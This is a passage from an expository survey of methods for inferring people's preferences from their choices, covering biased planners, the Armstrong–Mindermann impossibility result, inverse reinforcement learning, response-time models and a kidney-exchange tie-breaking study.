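Naive planning can explain the detour. Suppose a donut is worth 10 when she gets it but −8 one step later, when she feels unwell, and a meal at the cafe is worth nothing at first but 10 one step later. In the table, a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + d).

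| Destination | Value at the start | Value one step from the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| First donut branch, 3 steps from the start | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | |
| Second donut branch, 4 steps | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 |
| Cafe by the short route, 6 steps | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| Cafe by the long route, 8 steps | 10/10 = 1.00 | |

A naive walker heads for the cafe by the short route because that option has the highest value at the start, 1.25. Three steps later the donut is worth more to her than the cafe, and she gives in. A sophisticated walker foresees that the short route will end in a donut, which is worth only 0.67 to her at the start, so she takes the long route, which avoids both branches.

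An observer who knows that the walker is naive and what donuts are worth to her can reverse this reasoning to estimate c, the later benefit of the cafe meal. She did not go straight to the first branch, so c/8 must exceed 0.90, and she did not resist the second branch, so c/5 cannot exceed 2.33. This puts c between 7.2 and 11.7. A donut is worth only 2 in total, so she prefers the cafe even though she ate a donut.

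Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planning together. It compares many possible people, each with their own combination of these, and finds which of them are likely to have taken the observed route. From the detour, it infers that the walker is either naive or extremely erratic. If the long route passes a noodle shop that is closed that day, another explanation is that the walker wanted noodles and may not have known about the closure.

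One experiment compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges. The same person went out for lunch three times, ate donuts twice and reached the cafe once, by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise. Of the 50 judges, 27 (54 percent) thought the person preferred the cafe. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the program, but it suggests that many people do more than count choices.

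Background knowledge also affected the judgments. When 120 judges had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation for the detour and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the long route. Other judges, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for the second branch. The program's three leading explanations for each route were the same as theirs.

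The walkers were imaginary, so the experiments could not test whether the program recovers anyone's real preferences. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority. The program also accounts for only the biases its designers included.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing in advance which mistakes a person makes. They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, gives the value to the person of each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and limitations. The result is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

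p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the entire policy. This removes sampling error, and the observer has nothing more to learn by watching.

Even so, any reward function can fit any policy π. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Paired with any reward function, this planner explains the behaviour perfectly.

Suppose that Mara now takes tea every morning, whatever else is on offer. Armstrong and Mindermann's three main examples of a perfect but unhelpful explanation become:

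| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mara loves tea | 1 for tea, 0 for anything else | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Mara hates tea and chooses perversely | −1 for tea, 0 for anything else | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Mara is indifferent and follows a habit | 0 for everything | Ignores rewards and takes tea |

They call all three "degenerate". The first treats whatever a person does as what they want. That sounds sensible for Mara, but for the smoker it implies that every cigarette was the right choice.

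This problem is more serious than the familiar ambiguities in utility scales. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change which drink Mara prefers, but the explanations in the table disagree about whether she should have tea at all. Someone who relied on the wrong one could do her a lot of harm. Suppose a host has to serve her tea or coffee, and each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to her. Whichever drink the host serves, she may lose as much as 2 compared with the other. Tossing a coin reduces the largest possible expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and others which implies that, when the reward function could be anything, no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible one.

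### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might expect this principle to rule out a planner that takes the worst option, because it sounds more complicated than one that takes the best.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Their argument against Occam's razor has three steps:

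1. Take any planner and reward function that explain the person's behaviour, and write the shortest program that describes them.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now describes the policy.
3. Add a short instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "ignore rewards and follow this policy".

The degenerate explanations are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. A similar argument applies to reversed preferences. If we negate the reward function in the correct explanation and make the planner negate it again before using it, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program's length changes only slightly.

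A small difference in program length can still matter. A standard way of formalizing Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit of program. If reversing the preferences took 10 extra bits, the correct explanation would be 1,024 times as probable as the reversed one. The proof limits the difference in length but does not show which version is shorter, which may depend on the programming language.

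The argument is only semi-formal in places, including the choice of language. In a language with a one-symbol command for the correct planner and reward function, the correct explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the added instructions are short, but they rely on intuition to decide what counts as short.

The argument about the length of the correct explanation is also informal. If that explanation were as short as the degenerate ones, Occam's razor would at least not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is much longer, but they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative and state the conclusion as a conjecture. In an experiment they discuss, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The policy already records what each person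 would pay after seeing each number. A correct explanation must also specify which price reflects the person's real preference and how far each of the other prices departs from it.

They give two reasons to think this takes a lot of extra information. First, people disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side, so explaining their behaviour means settling many questions that the behaviour leaves open. Second, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour, and none has won general acceptance. Both reasons are suggestive, but neither rules out a short rule that nobody has found yet.

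Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Also counting the program's running time does not help, because following a habit takes no longer than the behaviour itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows a reward of zero everywhere, and no reward function is simpler. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows "take the option with the highest reward", which is about as simple as a planner can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would not help either, because one could divide the situations into two groups and use a different degenerate explanation for each.

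### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a minimal set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

The table shows which explanations of Mara's tea drinking remain possible under various assumptions.

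| What the observer does or assumes | Loves tea | Hates tea, chooses perversely | Indifferent, follows a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches for more mornings | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Assumes that when she has a preference, she follows it more than half the time | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Assumes this, and that she is not indifferent | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Moves the cups around and sees that she still takes the tea | Possible | Possible | Possible |
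| Does this, and assumes that her habits depend only on where a cup stands | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |

Assuming that people usually follow their preferences works well for slips of the tongue but gives the wrong answer for the smoker. An observer could instead assume that people's regrets reveal their mistakes. This gives the right answer for the smoker, but the behaviour itself does not support it, because expressing regret is also behaviour, and a planner could produce insincere regrets as easily as perverse choices. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with trivial details such as the order of the questions.

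Evidence about how someone reached a decision could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who matches her opponent's bet. She may want to win the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and think from his confident manner that he holds the better cards. The same action is consistent with exactly opposite rewards. If the player were a program, one could read its code to see which estimate it used and how. But one would still have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and human brains have no such labels.

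Armstrong and Mindermann also use planners and rewards to define manipulation. They say an agent overrides a person's preferences when it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. If a misleading advertisement persuades Mara to buy a product, her behaviour fits both a rational planner with a desire for the product and a planner disrupted by the advertisement with unchanged preferences. Whether the advertisement overrode her preferences depends on which explanation is right, so an observer again needs an assumption about mistakes.

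### Restricting the planner

Evans and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only a short list of planners. None of them chooses perversely or ignores rewards completely, except in the extreme case of pure noise. With such a list, behaviour can be very informative, as the range for the value of the cafe meal showed. But the true planner has to be on the list. If the analyst had left out naive planning, the detour would have looked like noise.

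One could make the list longer and use the data to choose from it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a paper then under review, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, as a promising first attempt. Its planner starts close to softmax and has many parameters that are adjusted to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. The starting point matters because a flexible enough planner could make any reward function fit the behaviour.

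Another approach is to treat biases as the best use of limited time and mental effort, which would make some planners more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice. Explaining biases as good adaptations to our ancestors' environment would also require assuming that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which Armstrong and Mindermann think is clearly false.

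Even when the analyst is certain that the planner is softmax, its variability can be interpreted in more than one way. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) proves that two kinds of people behave identically. One kind has tastes that receive a random Gumbel disturbance before every choice, and always takes the best option at that moment. The other has steady tastes but also values varying their choices. Suppose Mara drinks coffee on 30 percent of mornings and tea on the others. If her tastes vary, coffee was the better drink for her on the mornings she chose it. If she values variety, she would lose something by having the same drink every day. If her coffees are errors, as Evans and colleagues' model would assume, a host should serve her tea every time.

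### Watching people in different environments

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem in which the planner is known but the rewards are not. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that a trivial answer always fits, because softmax choice reproduces a person's behaviour exactly if the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often they take it.

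Mara might turn left out of her house 90 percent of the time because the tea shop is on the left. The trivial answer gives turning left a reward of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and turning right a reward of ln 0.1, or −2.30, which means that she likes turning left. If the shop moves to the right, this answer predicts that she will still turn left 90 percent of the time, but if she wants tea, she will turn left only 10 percent of the time.

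Watching her after the move solves the problem. Let a be how much more she enjoys turning left than right, and let t be the value of reaching the shop. If she now turns right 90 percent of the time, the log-odds of turning left give two equations:

- before the move: a + t = 2.2
- after the move: a − t = −2.2

The only solution is a = 0 and t = 2.2, so she cares about the tea and not the direction. Rawat and Rust cite a general proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch from 2021 that observing a person in two environments determines the rewards, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two.

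However, this works only if the planner is known. Someone who hates tea (t = −2.2) and reverses all their preferences would behave the same way in both environments. So would someone who is indifferent and has a habit of walking to the tea shop. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further environments add nothing unless the observer restricts the planner.

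Some predictions don't require a second environment. Suppose that before the shop moves, someone offers Mara a payment worth 1 unit of utility for turning right. The log-odds of turning left fall from 2.2 to 1.2, so she should turn left about 77 percent of the time. The prediction is the same whether she likes tea or turning left. Rawat and Rust report that economists have identified several classes of predictions that hold under every reward function that fits the data.

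### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because they have not yet discovered what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who samples many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer sees which films the viewer watches, but not how much the viewer enjoys them. The paper examines what the observer can infer under two models of learning.

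The weaker model assumes only that the viewer's average regret, here the enjoyment lost by not watching the best kind of film from the start, shrinks to zero. An observer can then find the best option by always guessing the viewer's last choice. The observer's total loss is at most the viewer's own regret plus 1 for the first guess, when there is no earlier choice to copy.

But the observer cannot learn how much better the best option is. Suppose two viewers both value thrillers at 1, but one values comedies at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If both watch comedies less and less often, at the same pace, average regret shrinks to zero for both. The observer sees identical behaviour and can't tell which viewer likes comedies almost as much as thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of prediction can avoid this problem.

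Their other model assumes softmax choice based on the viewer's current opinions, which become accurate over time. This viewer never stops making errors, so the observer can use them to infer the sizes of the differences in utility, as with Ge and colleagues' renter. Suppose the viewer chooses thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. On a scale where the noise parameter is 1, the utility gap is ln 2, or 0.69, between thrillers and comedies, and ln 3, or 1.10, between comedies and documentaries. The viewer's early choices distort these shares, but they matter less as the record gets longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error in the estimated rewards. The observer has to know how noisy the viewer's choices are, and the viewer's opinions have to become correct eventually. Someone who permanently misjudges what they enjoy,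 or who learns a bad habit, would not satisfy the second condition.

### Different biases that fit equally well

Economists have proposed many models of people who choose by simple procedures instead of maximizing utility. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, wrote a program that lists every version of such a model that fits a person's choices. Many versions can fit even a very small data set.

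Their first example has three options and four choices. Translated into drinks, someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea, and tea when all three are available. No single ranking can explain this, but each of these accounts does:

| Model | How the person chooses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Rejects juice whenever coffee is available, then follows the ranking | Juice, tea, coffee |
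| Limited attention | Overlooks tea when the only alternative is juice, and overlooks juice when all three are available | Tea, coffee, juice |
| Overwhelming choice | Overlooks coffee whenever tea is available, and overlooks juice too when all three are available | Coffee, juice, tea |

Each drink comes first in one of the rankings. The three models differ in what they allow the person to reject or overlook. Twelve versions of the first model, 11 of the second and 6 of the third fit these four choices.

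Akgün and Gerasimou then analysed two experiments in which members of a knitting website chose between patterns for four dresses or five ponchos. A single ranking explained all the choices of 195 of the 277 people in the dress experiment and 169 of the 336 in the poncho experiment. The limited-attention model explained the choices of 75 of the remaining 82 people in the dress experiment and all of the other 167 in the poncho experiment.

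The model is so flexible that it also explained 37 percent of simulated people who chose dresses at random, and every simulated person who chose ponchos at random. Its perfect fit to the poncho data is therefore no evidence that people chose the way the model describes. The most general version of shortlisting explained only 5 and 10 percent of the real people whose choices a single ranking could not explain, but just 1.2 and 0.3 percent of the simulated people who chose at random.

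Akgün and Gerasimou narrow down the explanations by preferring those closer to rational choice. For example, they discard a version of the limited-attention model if another version has the same ranking but requires the person to overlook fewer options. In the dress experiment, this reduced the average number of versions per person from 1,932 to 8. Such a rule is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it presumes that people are as rational as their choices allow.

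No single ranking perfectly explained the choices of 82 people in the dress experiment and 167 in the poncho experiment. For these people, the researchers also tried keeping an ordinary ranking and counting the choices that contradicted it as mistakes. Each person usually had only one best-fitting ranking, almost always with one or two mistakes. For 68 percent of these people in the dress experiment and 80 percent in the poncho experiment, the fit was better than random choices would be likely to achieve.

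A single best ranking is easier to use, but it can still be wrong. In the drinks example, the ranking tea, coffee, juice contradicts one of the four choices, while every other ranking contradicts at least two. An analyst who counts mistakes would therefore conclude that the person likes tea best, but if the person was using the shortlist in the table, they actually like juice best.

### Separating beliefs from rewards

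The walker who wanted noodles made a mistake about the world, not about her own preferences. Choices depend on both beliefs and rewards, so it is hard to infer either from them. Suppose someone's log-odds of walking to the noodle shop instead of staying at home are 1, and the trip is worth nothing if the shop is closed. Under softmax choice with a noise parameter of 1, the probability they assign to the shop being open, multiplied by the value of the noodles, must equal 1. They may be certain that it is open and value the noodles at 1, or think there is a 50 percent chance that it is open and value them at 2.

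The number of unknowns grows quickly in larger problems. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, the choice probabilities provide 20 independent numbers. There are 30 rewards to estimate, and it takes 270 more numbers to describe what the person expects each action to lead to.

According to Rawat and Rust, analysts commonly assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the shop is open on half of all days, an analyst who assumes this will estimate the value of the noodles at 2. But if the person wrongly believes that the shop is always open, the correct value is 1. Some newer methods learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without estimating the probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations.

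Analysts can also fix the value of one action in each situation and measure the others against it. One study of serialized fiction readers assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero, which is plausible for readers who can stop at any time. In general, though, a model with a wrong assumption of this kind still fits past behaviour perfectly, but its estimated rewards are wrong, and the error can distort predictions about new circumstances.

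When the rewards are known, analysts can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and others. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers could use the directions in which players serve to infer how they think each direction affects their chances. The researchers still had to restrict the form these beliefs could take, and concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted.

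In most areas of life, nobody can specify the rewards as confidently as in a tennis match. Rawat and Rust report relatively little work so far on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on determining whether they choose badly because they hold false beliefs or because they cannot work out the best action.

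## Using response times and other evidence beyond the choice, from 2018

The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's law both assume symmetric noise, which implies that the option someone chooses more often has the higher utility. If the noise is asymmetric, the option chosen more often can have the lower utility, so even an analyst who knows that someone isn't perverse or misinformed can get that person's preferences backwards.

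Suppose Mara chooses between tea and coffee on 100 mornings. On 70 of them, she prefers tea by 1 unit of utility. On the other 30, she has slept badly and prefers coffee by 4 units. She chooses tea 70 times, but coffee has the higher average utility, because tea's average utility minus coffee's is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. A host who had to serve her the same drink every morning should serve coffee.

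*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) defines the preferred option as the one with the higher average utility. If the noise can have any shape, choice frequencies alone can never show which option that is. The paper's example uses the utility formula from Bhatia and Loomes's gambles, with α again varying evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. Someone with these tastes takes a sure $1 over a 1-in-20 chance of $20 on 60 percent of occasions, yet the gamble's average utility is 0.05 higher.

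That conclusion depends on how one scales utility. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors set the utility of $1 to 1 for every value of α. If they had set the utility of $20 to 1 instead, the sure dollar would come out ahead, also by about 0.05. An average over changing tastes is meaningful only if a unit of utility is worth the same on every occasion.

### What the timing of choices adds

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues solve this by recording how long each choice takes. Like the test for circular preferences, their method relies on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger, as an experiment on favourite colours showed in 1937. They assume that the time depends only on how much more a person likes one option than the other at that moment, and that a larger difference always produces a faster choice. Equal times then imply equal differences, which puts choices from different occasions on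 a common scale.

Let p be the share of mornings on which Mara chooses tea, and let F(t) be the share of her choices of a given drink that take at most t seconds. Their first theorem says that tea's average utility is at least as high as coffee's if, for every t,

p × F(t) for tea ≥ (1 − p) × F(t) for coffee

In other words, Mara must have made at least as many tea choices as coffee choices within every time limit the analyst might pick. The analyst can then pair every coffee choice with a different tea choice that was at least as fast. In each pair, the difference in favour of tea was at least as large as the difference in favour of coffee, so the average can't favour coffee.

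The table applies this criterion to three possible records. The first is the example above, assuming that a choice takes 4 seconds when the difference is 1 unit and 1 second when it is 4 units.

| Mara's 100 choices | Tea and coffee choices within 1 second | Within 4 seconds | Within 8 seconds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tea in 4 s, 30 coffee in 1 s | 0 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | None |
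| 70 tea in 4 s, 30 coffee in 8 s | 0 and 0 | 70 and 0 | 70 and 30 | Tea |
| 35 tea in 1 s, 35 tea in 4 s, 30 coffee in 1 s | 35 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | Tea |

In the first row, the criterion keeps the analyst from wrongly concluding that Mara prefers tea, but it doesn't show that she prefers coffee. The times imply only that she felt larger differences when she chose coffee, not how much larger. If those differences had been 2 units instead of 4, tea would have had the higher average utility, by 0.1, and the coffee choices would still have been faster. The criterion can never show a preference for the option chosen less often, because the other option is always ahead once the time limit is long enough. To recover the −0.5, the analyst would need to know exactly how long she takes to choose at each size of difference.

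Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors prove that if the noise is symmetric, the criterion identifies every preference correctly, given enough data. The result covers the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models as special cases. But the analyst has to compare whole distributions of response times, so each person must answer the same question many times.

### Predicting choices between untested pairs

If the analyst assumes symmetric noise, the majority choice identifies the preference on any pair the person has compared. Response times then help with pairs the person hasn't compared. Suppose Mara chooses tea over juice 80 percent of the time and coffee over juice 60 percent of the time. It doesn't follow that she prefers tea to coffee, because her choices between coffee and juice may be noisier.

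The published version of *Time Will Tell* (2021) solves this by finding how long Mara takes when the difference she feels is exactly average. With symmetric noise, the difference between tea and juice is above its average on half of all occasions. She chooses tea on all of those occasions, and they are her fastest tea choices. They make up 62.5 percent of her tea choices (0.5/0.8), so the analyst needs the 62.5th percentile of her times for choosing tea. For coffee over juice, the same reasoning gives the 83rd percentile (0.5/0.6). If the time is 3 seconds for tea and 2 seconds for coffee, coffee has the larger average lead over juice. Mara therefore prefers coffee to tea, even though she chooses tea over juice more often than she chooses coffee over juice.

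Under the stronger assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, as in Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V, the analyst can predict how often Mara would choose tea over coffee. Suppose she takes 3 seconds to choose when coffee's lead over juice is at its average. Whenever she picks tea over juice in less than 3 seconds, tea's lead over juice is larger than that average. With common noise, this happens exactly as often as she would choose tea over coffee, so if it happens on 73 of 100 mornings, the prediction is 73 percent. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same figure from the 80 and 60 percent choice rates, but it has to assume the shape of the noise, which this method infers from the response times.

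In a test on people's choices between snacks, the ranking method correctly predicted 80.7 percent of choices on pairs it had not used. Its predicted choice frequencies were off by 23.7 percentage points on average, worse than the 20.9 from an earlier analysis of the same data with a specific psychological model.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, test a response-time method on two data sets of choices between lotteries. They used each person's choices involving one lottery to predict that person's choices among the others. The response-time method was right 76 percent of the time in one data set and 72 percent in the other, compared with 60 and 59 percent for the best of four standard methods. When they predicted choice frequencies instead, at least one standard method did better in each data set.

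All four standard methods calculate utilities from a formula with a single number for each person's attitude to risk. Part of the 16-point and 13-point gains may therefore come from dropping the formula, which an analyst could do without response times. The response-time method assumes that each person has a consistent ranking, but Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani found circular preferences in the same two data sets.

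### Inferring preferences without seeing the choice

In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) ask whether response times could replace choices. They imagine that Anne and Bob each take 5 seconds to decide between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and that we don't see what they choose. The equal times suggest equally strong preferences, but each of them might prefer either option. We then raise the later payment to $50, which makes the decision easier for someone who already wanted to wait and harder for someone who wanted the money today. If Anne now takes 6 seconds and Bob takes 4, Bob is probably the patient one. This inference depends on the assumption that both of them prefer more money to less.

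In experiments on response times, 100 people chose between gambles and sure amounts, 41 chose between money now and money later, and 30 chose how to divide money with a stranger. People took longest when they were close to indifferent. When people were ranked by loss aversion, patience or dislike of inequality, the rankings based on response times agreed with those based on choices significantly more than expected by chance. People were also more likely to reverse a slow choice than a fast one when they saw the same question again.

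Konovalov and Krajbich describe the estimates from response times alone as a proof of concept. Their task was relatively easy because they assumed a formula for utility and had to estimate only one number per person.

People also infer each other's preferences from response times. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who instantly picks a movie over hiking but hesitates before picking a movie over a museum. The two choices alone don't show whether the friend prefers museums or hiking, but the hesitation suggests museums. Participants in the paper's experiments used response times to predict new choices, and they drew weaker conclusions when they knew the person was choosing carelessly. The experiments tested how observers reason, so they are only indirect evidence that such inferences are accurate.

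### Response times in machine learning

Both of these papers use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. Evidence builds up faster when the utilities are further apart. If v is the utility difference and a is the threshold, the simplest version gives

Chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

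Average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with log-odds of 2av. If an analyst scores each choice as 1 or −1, depending on which option the person picks, the average score divided by the average decision time equals v/a. The analyst can use this ratio to estimate the utility difference.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this ratio to estimate how much a person values each feature of the options. They give the example of a shopper who skips almost every product an online store recommends. The skips look alike in the choice data, but the shopper probably skips faster when they dislike a product than when it tempts them.

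In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the idea to complex reward models. Their method first estimates the average decision time for each pair, and they designed it so that small errors in those estimates barely affect the final utilities. The table sets a to 1. Its last column, calculated from their large-sample formulas, shows how many choices without response times are needed to match the accuracy of 100 timed choices.

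| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time | Untimed choices needed to match 100 timed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 118 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 181 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | about 680 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | about 18,600 |

Response times add a great deal of information when a person strongly prefers one option, but little when the preference is weak. If someone chooses the same option 20 times out of 20, the utility difference could be 2 or 4, but they would decide about twice as fast if it were 4.

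These gains depend on the drift-diffusion model being correct, and both papers tested their methods on answers simulated from that model. Li and colleagues first fitted it to data from people in three earlier experiments. Sawarni and colleagues used a large collection of AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times. The results therefore show that the methods work if people behave as the model predicts. *ResponseRank* (2025), another paper on reward models, cites some evidence from real response times that people often answer faster when a model trained only on choices estimates a larger utility difference.

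### When fast choices mislead

A choice can be slow even when it isn't a near-tie, because the person looked away from the screen or the options are complicated. Sawarni and colleagues note that when people compare texts, the time they need before they start deciding may depend on the text. If an analyst ignores this, a clear preference between two long answers from a language model could look like a close call. Li and colleagues warn that crowd workers' attention varies, and suggest tracking eye movements to filter out unreliable times. Response times are also hard to compare between people, since Anne may answer faster than Bob just because she is younger or relies on a rule of thumb.

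Random delays are the least harmful. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors prove that with symmetric noise in utility, their criterion still works if the delays have an independent source and don't systematically make choices slower when preferences are strong than when they are weak.

Habits are worse, because they produce fast choices whatever the person wants. In one of the earlier accounts of Mara's choices, she prefers coffee to tea but takes the first-named drink, tea, without thinking 70 percent of the time. Suppose these unthinking choices take 1 second and her considered choices of coffee take 3. She then chooses tea more often than coffee within every time limit above 1 second, and coffee is never ahead. The criterion therefore wrongly implies that she prefers tea. A smoker who lights up without hesitation would mislead the analyst in the same way. Response times are also behaviour, so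 Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result still applies unless the analyst assumes something about how preferences affect response times.

Some psychologists interpret fast choices as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate. On that view, Mara's slow choices might be the better guide to what she wants. Gates and colleagues cite research showing that differences in strength of preference can also explain the findings behind this view.

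### What people choose when they are unsure of the facts

What a person knew when they chose is another source of evidence. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that preferences can be easier to infer from choices made under uncertainty than from choices made with all the facts. They consider an official who decides whether to quarantine travellers during an outbreak. If a perfectly accurate test shows that a traveller is healthy, every official will let the traveller go, however much they value public health or freedom of movement. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different values may decide differently.

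Let q be the probability that a traveller is infected. Let c be the cost of quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the cost of releasing an infected one, on a scale where the two add up to 1. Releasing the traveller has an expected cost of q(1 − c), and quarantining them has an expected cost of (1 − q)c. The official should quarantine the traveller when the first cost is at least as high as the second, which simplifies to

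q ≥ c

The official's threshold therefore equals c. If the official releases everyone whose probability of infection is 18 percent or less and quarantines everyone at 22 percent or more, c is between 0.18 and 0.22. At c = 0.2, the official considers releasing an infected traveller four times as bad as quarantining a healthy one. If every probability were 0 or 1, any c between 0 and 1 would fit the decisions.

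The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 72 decisions are enough for a 95 percent chance of locating c to within 0.05. If only a tenth of the cases are uncertain and the rest are obvious, it takes about 740. Doubling the precision doubles these numbers, rather than quadrupling them as it would with noisy choices, because this official never makes a random error. A single error, such as releasing a traveller who is almost certainly infected, could mean that no threshold fits every decision.

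The observer must also know the probability of infection in each case, and the official must judge it correctly. Otherwise a false belief can look like a different preference, as with the noodle shop. An official with a c of 0.4 who mistakes a 20 percent risk for a 40 percent one would appear to have a c of 0.2.

Laidlaw and Russell do allow some systematic mistakes. A doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack might ignore part of their medical records but make the best possible use of the rest. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, they may still be able to work out from uncertain cases how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove a similar result for an observer who has only a list of possibilities for what the doctor ignores, with a further assumption about how the best decision rules for those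 possibilities are related.

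## Uses in small decision domains, from 2018

When a decision depends on only a few attributes, researchers can describe each option by those attributes and ask people to choose between two options. Since 2018, several groups have turned these choices into priorities that software could apply. They have most closely studied who should receive a kidney when two patients need it.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

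Someone who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of trades that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie. For example, a pair with a type A patient and a type B donor could trade with either of two pairs that have a type B patient and a type A donor. The standard algorithm chooses arbitrarily which type B patient misses out.

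Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break these ties. They first asked 100 people which attributes should count. Age, behaviour that affects health and general health came up most often. The researchers gave each attribute two possible values, creating eight imaginary patients, and asked 289 other people to choose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers.

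| Patient | Comparisons won | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
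| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

A second version of the model built each strength from the attributes. Being 70 multiplied a patient's strength by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. (The paper's table seems to print these strengths in the wrong rows, since they multiply correctly only if one puts them in the order of the patients' ID numbers.)

The first patient's score is four times the second's, but this doesn't mean that saving the first is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues therefore designed their algorithm so that the scores can't reduce the number of transplants. It finds the largest possible number, then picks the set of trades with the highest total score among those that reach it.

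In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found a match for about 62 percent of pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. The results barely changed when the researchers used evenly spaced scores between 1 and 0.993 in the same order, so this use needs only the ranking.

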